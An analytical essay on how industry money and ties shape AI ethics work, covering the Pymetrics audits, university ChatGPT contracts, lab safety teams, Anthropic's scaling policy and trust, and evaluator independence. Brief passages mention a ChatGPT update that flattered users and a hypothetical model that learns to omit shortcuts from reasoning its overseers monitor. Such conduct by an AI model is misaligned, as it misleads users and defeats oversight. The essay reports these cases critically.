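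They proposed a shared register of research funding, a much larger place for activists, and open debates on the conference programme. They also disclosed a social relationship with the founder of Parity, a competitor of Pymetrics. FAccT had already suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021 and begun to ask for more detailed funding disclosures by 2022. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, credits the conference with research that often counters what technology executives want the public to believe. A critic could reply that publishing such work only makes FAccT look more open than it is. A better test is whether criticism changed how anyone did research, and the next study of Pymetrics offers some evidence that it did.

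### What the audit missed

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern, examined about 4.2 million applications that Pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022. The aggregate results looked acceptable, with the models recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics had reached a similar conclusion in its own research.

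The team then looked at each position separately, as US guidelines do in defining discrimination. It found that 10.6% of positions failed the four-fifths rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

Pooling can hide such failures. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs:

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
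|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0.67 (fails) |
| B | 50 | 60 | 0.83 (passes) |
| Both together | 110 | 100 | 0.91 (passes) |

A Black applicant who wants job A gets no benefit from the model for job B.

The 2020 audit avoided this mistake because it examined how Pymetrics tested individual models. Its weakness was that the company ran these tests, before releasing a model, on a reference group of earlier players with equal numbers from each racial group. A model can treat that group evenly and still treat applicants for a particular job unevenly. Wilson and colleagues wrote that they could not directly audit whether the reference group was representative. They were partly reassured by the company's later checks on real applicants, but the audit did not cover those checks.

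The audit could show that the code correctly ran the test Pymetrics described, but not that the models treated real applicants evenly. The auditors' report blurred this distinction by stating that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". An employer who read only that sentence would have been reassured that the models treated real applicants evenly, which nobody had checked.

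The newer study does not prove that the auditors misread the code, because it covers models from before and after the audit, and presumably some that Pymetrics had customised for particular employers, which the audit excluded. Only about 40% of applicants gave their race. Failing the four-fifths rule can start an investigation but does not by itself make a hiring procedure illegal. One of the researchers told Marketplace that Pymetrics actively tries to eliminate bias but still ends up with it.

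The study supports the critics on scope and independence, but less so on fairness. Young and colleagues thought the four-fifths rule too narrow a definition of fairness, and yet Bommasani and colleagues found the disparities by applying that same rule to real applicants. The terms of the two projects also differed:

| | 2020 audit | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| What Pymetrics provided | Money, source code and data | Data |
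| Pymetrics employees among the authors | 4 of 8 | None of 5 |
| Whose scores the researchers checked for bias | A reference group's | Real applicants' |
| Could Pymetrics veto the findings? | No | No |
| Could it use the university's name in publicity? | Yes, in an initial press release | Only with written consent |

Bommasani and colleagues say their independence from Pymetrics is consistent with what Young and colleagues had recommended, but the company still had to agree to share the data. The researchers fear that their results will discourage other companies from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access. Lichtenberg reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) that Harver, Pymetrics' current owner, did not respond to a request for comment.

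This case also involved a binding rule, New York City's Local Law 144, which was passed in 2021 and requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Polli mentioned the Northeastern audit when she discussed the law with Axios, and said that it "could be a big moment for the responsible regulation of this field". She was therefore using the audit to support regulation, or at least regulation that Pymetrics had reason to expect it could satisfy. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) covered the Pymetrics tool.

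According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance appears to tell auditors to merge data from different employers and positions. If so, a company can satisfy the law while many of its individual models fail the four-fifths rule. This resembles the symbolic compliance that Edelman found in employers' equal opportunity offices. Nothing shows that the Northeastern audit caused the flaw in the guidance. But a university's approval of one kind of test can make that test look sufficient, and lawmakers may then require it instead of a better one.

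### A donation instead of a contract

In 2019, Facebook announced a donation of $7.5 million over five years as initial funding for the AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich. The money was a gift rather than payment for evaluating a product, and the university said Facebook had set no conditions on the research. On those terms, the centre's researchers were freer than the Northeastern team, which had agreed in advance not to ask certain questions.

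However, a donation is harder to judge than an audit. The Northeastern contract specified a task, and other researchers could later check how well the auditors had done it. A general gift for ethics research sets no such task, so a centre that chose never to study Facebook would break no promise, and its researchers might sincerely prefer other subjects. Temporary funding also gives a centre some reason to avoid offending its donor, since it will eventually need a renewal or another funder.

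Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, argued that outcomes are what count. By that standard, the best evidence of independence would be research that criticized Facebook's products, especially if it led the company to change one. The absence of conditions allows such research but does not show that anyone did it.

### ChatGPT at California State University

When a university adopts an AI product for teaching, it pays the company rather than receiving money from it. California State University (CSU), a public system with 23 campuses, signed a contract with OpenAI on January 17, 2025, according to DeHoyos's student opinion piece *A dirty secret in disguise*, which complained that the faculty had not consented. CSU bought ChatGPT Edu, a university version of the chatbot with higher usage limits and better security. It did not invite competing bids, according to Michigan Public's *This big university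 system is embracing AI* (2026).

CSU's chancellor, Mildred García, said that a wider set of AI agreements, including this one, would make the system a global leader in "responsible and equitable adoption". Public records obtained by the Los Angeles news outlet LAist give the cost of the first contract, and Local News Matters (2026) reported the terms of its renewal in May 2026:

| Period | Cost | People covered | Cost per person |
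|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | $1.9 million | 40,000 | $48 for six months |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | $15 million | 500,000 | $30 a year |
| Three years from July 2026 | $13 million a year | About 533,000 | $24 a year |

The price per person has fallen, but Torres (2026) reports in *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* that only about 47% of staff and students had activated their accounts. If that share stays the same, CSU will pay about $52 a year for each activated account, including some whose owners logged in only once.

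CSU renewed the contract while facing budget cuts and a petition against it. More than 1,600 faculty members, students and alumni had signed the petition by March, as Mills Rodrigo reported in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (2026). In October, students at San Diego State called on the system to cancel the new contract, as Hyson reported in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026).

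The state's other large university system, the University of California (UC), followed in November. It will pay OpenAI $1.2 million a year from December, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the agreement covers all students and faculty. UC is smaller than CSU, but not ten times smaller. Unless the two agreements differ in ways the reports don't mention, OpenAI must want something from UC besides the fee, such as future customers or the use of the university's name.

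The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that UC faculty had warned that the agreement could signal "endorsement" of AI use in all courses. Their objection is about legitimation. A student who receives ChatGPT with a university login may reasonably assume that someone checked whether it is safe and good for learning, though the licence certifies neither. The licence can also give the company what Suchman calls cognitive legitimacy, because students who have had the chatbot since their first week may never think of it as something their university chose.

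The word "responsible" amounts to ethics washing if it rules nothing out. In *Inappropriate AI*, Milburn and Raley argue that universities' constant talk of "appropriate" use hides both the lack of evidence about which uses to permit and how far universities have become customers for technology built partly on their own research. They base this on policy documents and announcements, and do not examine what happens in classrooms. CSU is running 63 faculty-led projects on using AI in teaching, which may produce some of the missing evidence. But it extended access from 40,000 people to 500,000 after six months, which is very little time to learn how a chatbot affects a degree.

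None of this shows that the agreements have weakened any law. Their more immediate effect is on the universities, which may find it harder to criticize a product after recommending it to everyone on campus.

### Rejecting the products or supervising their use

*Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, by Guest, Suarez and colleagues, argues that a university's job is to counter the AI industry's marketing and to protect critical thinking, expertise and academic freedom. It compares academia's current welcome of AI companies with its earlier acceptance of the tobacco and oil industries' reasoning. It also rejects the claims that universities must embrace the future and that students are all cheating or all need AI.

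The philosophers Belic and Maheshwari share much of this suspicion in *Reshaping universities to suit the untested AI economy is wrong* (2026). They argue that nobody knows which AI skills employers will want in five years, and that employers can teach their own tools better than universities can. They also see little sense in reorganising a university around working alongside AI if the industry is trying to automate the work. They still think students should experiment with AI responsibly and learn how companies train these systems, when the systems fail and how they affect privacy and working life.

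A campus licence also gives students who can't afford a subscription the same tool as those who can, and the university can negotiate better security than students get from free accounts. These are good reasons for a licence if students are going to use chatbots anyway.

The effect on learning matters more. Kherroubi Garcia reports that in January 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warned that students may finish tasks faster but understand less when AI removes the effort that learning requires. The OECD linked the risk of disengagement to using AI "without a clear pedagogical purpose". This supports supervised use in courses where a teacher has such a purpose, but it is a poor argument for giving half a million people access before finding one.

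Belic and Maheshwari's position seems the better one, but it justifies buying much less than CSU did. Students can learn a lot about a chatbot's mistakes by catching them, and a few licences for particular courses would be enough for that. Those licences would also imply less approval than a contract covering everyone, and teachers could more easily opt out.

Universities can also run AI systems themselves. California's community colleges and UC are both discussing expanding their own systems to save money and avoid data security risks, according to LAist's *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). This would let students experiment with AI without advertising a particular company. It would do little to address Guest and colleagues' concern about critical thinking, since a student can have a university's chatbot write an essay as easily as OpenAI's.

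## Safety teams and safety research inside the labs

Unlike a university that lends an AI company its name, safety researchers on a lab's own staff can change its models, though the lab pays them, sets their deadlines and decides whether to take their advice. Critics say these researchers make the lab look responsible and help it hire people, reassure officials and sell products, and so speed up the development they are trying to restrain.

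### The accusation from within the field

Many of these critics belong to the AI safety community. They agree with lab leaders that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they object to how labs benefit from people who hold that belief. Some have complained to career advisers who recommend jobs at labs, even jobs in IT support or product engineering, as a way to reduce the danger. Someone who joins a lab because of its reputation for safety may spend years making its models more powerful.

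Anthropic's chief executive agrees that safety attracts staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of something responsible it does. He has also talked about safety to investors. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he said at the Nasdaq exchange that the company had "an obsession with safety and public benefit" from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, though nobody can say how much of that the safety message brought in.

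Safety research can also improve the product directly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, developed a method that trains a system on people's comparisons of its outputs, so that it produces the kind they prefer. They wanted to teach goals that are hard to write down. The method later helped OpenAI turn a program that predicts text into ChatGPT, whose success drew billions of dollars into the race for more capable models. Defenders can reply that somebody would have found the method anyway, and that a chatbot trained without it would be more dangerous as well as less useful.

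### The case for working inside a lab

Only employees can work on a lab's most capable models during training. An outside researcher usually gets a finished model, often through the same interface as customers, and can report a fault but not fix it. An employee can compare several ways of training the model and argue for the safest. Some defenders think a lab's safety staff are useful even if they have little power, because they may persuade colleagues over lunch and can raise the alarm if they see something reckless. Critics answer that this benefit depends on people speaking up, and that they can lose their jobs for it.

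Amodei also argues that a careful lab can improve its rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices they preferred. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is therefore using recruitment, which critics count as a harm of safety work, to try to improve the industry.

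Amodei concedes that the method works best for a leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals copy the leader's racing as well as its safety practices. Mowshowitz adds, and Amodei accepts, that a company can also set an example from second place. If so, the argument is a better justification for a careful lab than for a very fast one.

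Another objection is moral. So8res (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that people who build a dangerous technology because they can't stop their competitors have a greater duty to change the circumstances they complain about. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

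In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, according to Anthropic (2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such policies and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. They also say that the policies provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In this case voluntary safety work helped lawmakers write binding rules, the opposite of what the accusation predicts.

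Lawmakers mostly took from these policies the requirement to write and publish a framework. Edelman's warning about symbolic compliance applies here, because the companies had already shown lawmakers what a satisfactory document looks like. Still, a company can face a penalty for breaking a legal duty to publish, but not for dropping a voluntary policy. The break-even calculation counts better practices at rival labs as a benefit and faster development as a harm.

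### What ethics staff report

Studies suggest that ethics staff find it easier to set up procedures than to change products. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. Many had established release procedures, documentation and reusable technical tools. They had less influence on products because they had no authority over them, depended on senior managers for support and found it hard to argue about harms that had not happened yet.

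The arguments that did work were that a regulator might require a change or that it would improve the product. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". It can deal with faults that break a law or annoy customers, but does little when a harm falls on other people and no law covers it.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a much larger review, found a similar pattern in 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. In the earlier studies, employees who tested a product for unfairness mostly did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Studies from 2023 onwards describe regular testing and specialised jobs, and some employees now have performance targets for documenting a model's faults. Practitioners interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 for one study thought that companies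 had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

However, more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work a lower priority than developing and releasing AI. Staff said teams were too small and product managers set deadlines that left time only for superficial checks. Some feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. Companies usually brought in users only after settling a product's main features.

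The review found that staff often get money and attention for ethics work by pointing to a law, including one that has not passed yet. Ethics teams therefore draw some of their influence from the rules that critics accuse them of preventing. If an ethics team reassures officials so well that they drop a bill, the team loses one of its best arguments with its own managers.

This research mostly records what employees say about their influence. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though its findings are hardly favorable to the industry. The studies also cover many kinds of company. A safety team at a lab whose leaders fear a catastrophe may have more power than an ethics team at a bank, but its lab also faces faster-moving competition.

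Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, examines how competition affected ethical oversight at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong calls it "ethics suppression" when a company's formal ethical oversight barely affects its decisions. Unlike ethics washing, the term concerns what happens inside the company. Frimpong finds that competition shortened review time at all four companies, and that ethics staff could usually advise on a release but not stop it.

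These conclusions are plausible, but the study is weak evidence for them. Frimpong worked alone, using public documents, and chose companies partly because they had known controversies or internal dissent, so all four could be expected to show some. He reports less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treats the company as an example of the same risk. Showing that competition was the cause would require a comparison with companies under less competitive pressure.

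### The dismissal of Timnit Gebru

Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru is the best-known example of a company overruling its own ethics staff. In 2020 Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper on large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. They warned about the energy training uses, the prejudices models absorb from internet text, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding.

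Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google employees off it. She replied with conditions and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google ended her employment at once and described this as accepting her resignation, while Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said the paper had ignored relevant research. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. The paper appeared at the FAccT conference in March 2021.

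Gebru's team produced research that Google did not want to publish, so it was hardly a sham. But it lacked independence, because Google could decide whether its findings came out under the company's name and whether its leaders kept their jobs. The team's reputation helped Google until December 2020. After the dismissal it began to hurt the company, as many Google employees protested and FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship. A company that gains credibility from having respected critics on its staff can therefore lose it by silencing them, at least when they are well known enough for outsiders to notice.

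### Releases that safety work changed

A lab's decisions about particular models show most clearly whether its safety staff have real influence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to add stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, aimed mainly at stopping people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It built classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's replies and block dangerous ones. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop these tools and that some other companies have since introduced similar ones.

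OpenAI's experience a month earlier was less encouraging. It released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users had looked good. It then promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release. The testers' warning did not stop the update, but it helped to change the procedure once users had confirmed it.

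*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, replying to critics in October 2026, said Anthropic had held back its model Mythos for four months for safety reasons. Four months is a long time in this industry, and the delay probably cost the company revenue. But a lab can still use a model it doesn't sell, including to help build the next one. Holding back a release therefore does more to protect the public from misuse than to slow the AI race.

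On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It would also try out a voluntary 14-day wait before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next. Amodei wants legislators to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

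Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR, the outside evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a year that lost six weeks to the delay would still bring about 1.8 times the progress of a year at the old speed.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A critic could take this as proof that caution is good publicity, and a defender could say it shows other labs that they can be careful without losing investors. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence for either view, especially since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over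 the weekend. The delay may owe as much to critics outside the company as to the safety staff inside it. Earlier that month, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters.

### A promise to pause

The same company had weakened its best-known safety commitment nine months earlier. Under the original RSP, Anthropic said it would not train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to stop if necessary. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise and changed several others:

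| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Pause, with an exception if rivals press ahead | No promise to pause |
| Security against theft by foreign governments | Required for more capable future models | Recommended for the industry as a whole |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must argue in writing that it has made the risks acceptable | No such requirement |
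| Reports on overall risk | No regular reports | Published every three to six months |
| Future safety goals | Broad standards, mostly undefined | Specific public goals that are not binding |
| Better safeguards at a rival | No commitment | A serious effort to match them at similar cost |

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in April 2025, when it wrote into its policy, the Preparedness Framework, that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

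Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's promise had never been absolute. The first version of the RSP let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In an online discussion of the change, titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled pressing Anthropic employees about whether the company was speeding up AI development. On more than a dozen occasions, the critic said, employees had answered that the RSP bound the company and was the commitment to hold it to.

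This is close to safetywashing, though the employees may well have believed what they said. The RSP did constrain Anthropic where it required safeguards against weapons, but the promise to pause was much weaker than people at the company made it sound. Anthropic received credit for that promise for more than two years and dropped it before having to pause. But the promise does not seem to have prevented regulation, since California passed SB 53 while the promise was still in force.

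Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it would not keep. A lab that has promised less can also be more candid about what its models can do. Under the old system, they note, passing a threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, which gave it a reason not to admit that a model had passed one.

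This is a fair defence of dropping the promise, but it also supports binding rules. If no lab can be careful alone without falling behind, voluntary commitments will fail when they become too great a disadvantage, however sincere the safety staff are. Williams and Freund draw the same conclusion and say Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had. The company's calls for legislation have since become more specific.

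The replacements rely heavily on the company's own judgement. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had met one of its new goals almost three months early. Anthropic had built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards and compared it with outsiders who had competed for rewards. The work seems useful, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded. It can also revise the rules, and by July it had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

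### Safety tests that measure capability

Safety work is hard to judge by its results, even for people with no stake in the answer, because many safety tests partly measure a model's general ability. Ren and colleagues, whose paper gave "safetywashing" its technical sense, looked at how closely safety test scores follow that ability.

They first collected the results of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others. The team could therefore use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for most of the differences between models, to give each model a single capability score. They then compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety test, using a rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

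ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose five models rank from first to fifth on capability. If a safety test puts them in the same order except that the third and fourth models swap, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. If it ranks them third, first, fifth, second and fourth, Σ*d*² is 14 and ρ is 0.3. A lab could expect to raise its score on the first test just by training a more capable model.

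Ren and colleagues found that capability correlated highly with scores on several popular safety tests, including one of whether models repeat common misconceptions and one of moral judgement. Correlations were low for tests of social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. More capable models were less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Two ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy gave opposite impressions, because one also rewards the model for getting more answers right.

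An improvement on a safety test that correlates highly with capability may still be real, since a model that understands moral questions better may give less harmful advice. But the improvement would probably have come anyway as labs made their models more capable, so a safety team should not get the credit for it. The correlations could also reflect money, because the companies that can afford the largest models can also afford more safety training. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how closely a new safety test correlates with capability and concentrate on problems that greater capability will not solve.

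That advice also helps answer critics who say safety research speeds up development. Work on a problem that gets worse as models improve, such as dangerous knowledge, is less likely to be capability research labeled as safety research. Such work may still help a lab's sales, because businesses also want chatbots that resist manipulation.

Models can also become too capable for a test to show that they are safe. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, though passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. A lab that wanted to exaggerate its safety could exploit this uncertainty. Anthropic says that it added the safeguards when in doubt,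 but that the uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act.

### When a lab reports its own mistake

A safety measure can also look successful when it isn't. Suppose a lab penalizes a model for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a task instead of doing it properly, but accidentally applies the penalty to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers as well. The model might then mention fewer shortcuts in its reasoning without taking fewer.

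Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would think the model had become more honest, when in fact it had learned to leave the evidence out. If the lab published a description of the mistake, other developers could avoid repeating it. Outsiders could hardly discover it themselves, because they don't see the lab's training runs.

The disclosure would also make the lab look competent and candid. But the lab would have chosen which mistake to describe, and outsiders couldn't tell what it had left out, as with Facebook's published research. A report of an error that reflected badly on the lab's current practice or led it to postpone a product would be better evidence of openness. Even so, the public would be better off with the original disclosure than without it.

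### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make safety depend less on managers' goodwill. In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. At Anthropic, the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, choose their own successors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that protects directors from shareholder lawsuits when they put AI safety ahead of profit.

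An ethics team lacks the independence and power of Anthropic's trustees. Google's managers could dismiss Gebru, but Amodei can't dismiss the trustees, and the directors they choose could in principle dismiss him. Ordinary shareholders who want faster releases can't easily replace those directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) adds that the trust can stop some company decisions.

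The trust chooses four of the seven directors, but its majority may not be secure. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the shareholder vote, which lets them choose the other three. The board's nominating committee can reject one of the trust's four choices and put the matter to an employee vote, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). In a serious dispute, the trust and the founders could therefore have three directors each, with employees deciding who gets the last seat. Many employees joined because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, but they also stand to lose if the company falls behind.

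One of the trust's board seats was empty in October 2026, which left its directors with three of the six remaining votes. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive could break a tie under the rules before the share sale. The trust can regain its majority by filling the seat. Loops also noted that the trust's governing agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check how shareholders might dissolve the trust. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's power has no end date but that the company can amend it.

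Critics doubt that the trust will use the power it has. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that the trustees have no authority over "day to day decisions", and a former employee doubted that the trust had any meaningful power. Both spoke to The Verge, according to *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026). Chaudhry's point is also true of most boards, and a body that meets occasionally can still refuse to approve something important. Nobody outside the company can force the trustees and founders to balance society's interests, so the law professor Ann Lipton put the problem better when she said that people must simply trust them to do it.

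The RSP does give the trustees some specific decisions to make. Since February 2026, it has required both the trustees and the board to approve a risk report whenever Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from rivals' models. Companies in a race are tempted to argue this because each can point to the others. If the trustees ever reject the argument and Anthropic discloses this, outsiders will have good evidence that the trust constrains the company.

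## What makes an outside evaluator independent

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, outside evaluators have no say in who runs a lab. They influence the lab mainly by publishing what they find, so their work protects the public only if the lab can't prevent or punish unwelcome findings. An evaluator is independent, in the sense used here, if it doesn't need the lab's consent to choose its questions and methods, publish its findings and keep working.

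An outsider usually can't examine an unreleased model unless the lab allows it, so hardly any evaluator of such models fully meets this definition. It is more useful to check six parts of independence separately:

| Part | What to check |
|---|---|
| Money | Would the evaluator lose income after a bad finding? |
| Access | Can it examine the models and records it needs, for long enough? |
| Questions | Who decides what it tests and what counts as a failure? |
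| Publication | Can the lab block, edit or delay the findings? |
| Staff ties | Do the people doing the work have shares, friends or job prospects at the lab? |
| Continuity | Can the evaluator carry on if the lab objects? |

The team that audited Pymetrics could publish unfavorable findings, but it was less independent in choosing its questions because it had agreed to accept the company's standard of fairness.

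### The standard evaluators wrote for themselves

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that turns several of these parts of independence into a checklist. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues summarise the technical side of the AEF-1 standard in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). An evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to a model, and should ideally see its internal workings. It needs enough time and computing power to explore, and it must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The standard also requires that the company providing the system not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and that the evaluator publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose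 potential conflicts.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out gaps in these rules. Bak-Coleman also led the research on industry ties among social media researchers. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. The answer can truthfully be no even if a staff member left the company last month or has a job offer from it. By comparison, PNAS asks authors about the previous four years.

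Bak-Coleman gives the example of a person who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic while discussing a job with the company. The checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks, which was more than the checklist required. This let readers take the conflict into account but did not remove it. In another example, a METR contributor who had previously worked at OpenAI helped with a report that covered the company, and that report's checklist did not include this.

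AEF-1 also has weaker rules for competitors. It forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but only requires disclosure if a rival holds a stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that no public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic did have influence, it would presumably want Goodfire to be too harsh on OpenAI, so this conflict could make an evaluation unfair without making it lenient. Guidelines for American heart specialists handle the problem by letting panel members with ties to a rival manufacturer join the discussion but not vote.

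An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even if it has no money, shares or job offers at stake, and no checklist can remove that pressure.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) tries to protect the independence of evaluators who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want labs to admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and to give them access to the same systems and staff as the lab's own senior risk assessors. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the board, and to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding they can count on after an unflattering finding.

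The letter adds that evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. Anthropic may already fall short of this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as its evaluators. Accenture also helps clients adopt Anthropic's Claude, under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. This gives Accenture a financial interest in businesses trusting Claude, even if its evaluators are scrupulous.

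### Who designs a test and who supplies it

AEF-1 is useful for judging a particular evaluation, but less useful for judging whether an evaluator could do the work again next year, or without help. Adan and colleagues developed the PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) framework for that question.

Its central distinction is between two kinds of power, either of which an organisation can have without the other. *Design authority* is control over what gets tested and how, including which harms count and how to score the results. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computing power, data, money and access to models that the test requires.

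| | Evaluator controls the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator controls the design** | Constrained independence: it can run its own tests, within its budget | Dependent innovation: it designs tests that it can't run or repeat alone |
| **Others control the design** | Execution without design: it runs other people's tests | Extractive collaboration: it supplies data or labour to other people's tests |

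Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects. For example, African researchers designed a test called Uhura but ran it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' commercial interfaces, using free credits from OpenAI. The researchers could not examine the models' internal workings and had no guarantee that they could repeat the test on the next models. Adan and colleagues rated the project's independence as partial. They gave only two projects a high rating. One was by a South African team that mostly used its university's hardware and had no external funding, though it relied on volunteers to label its data.

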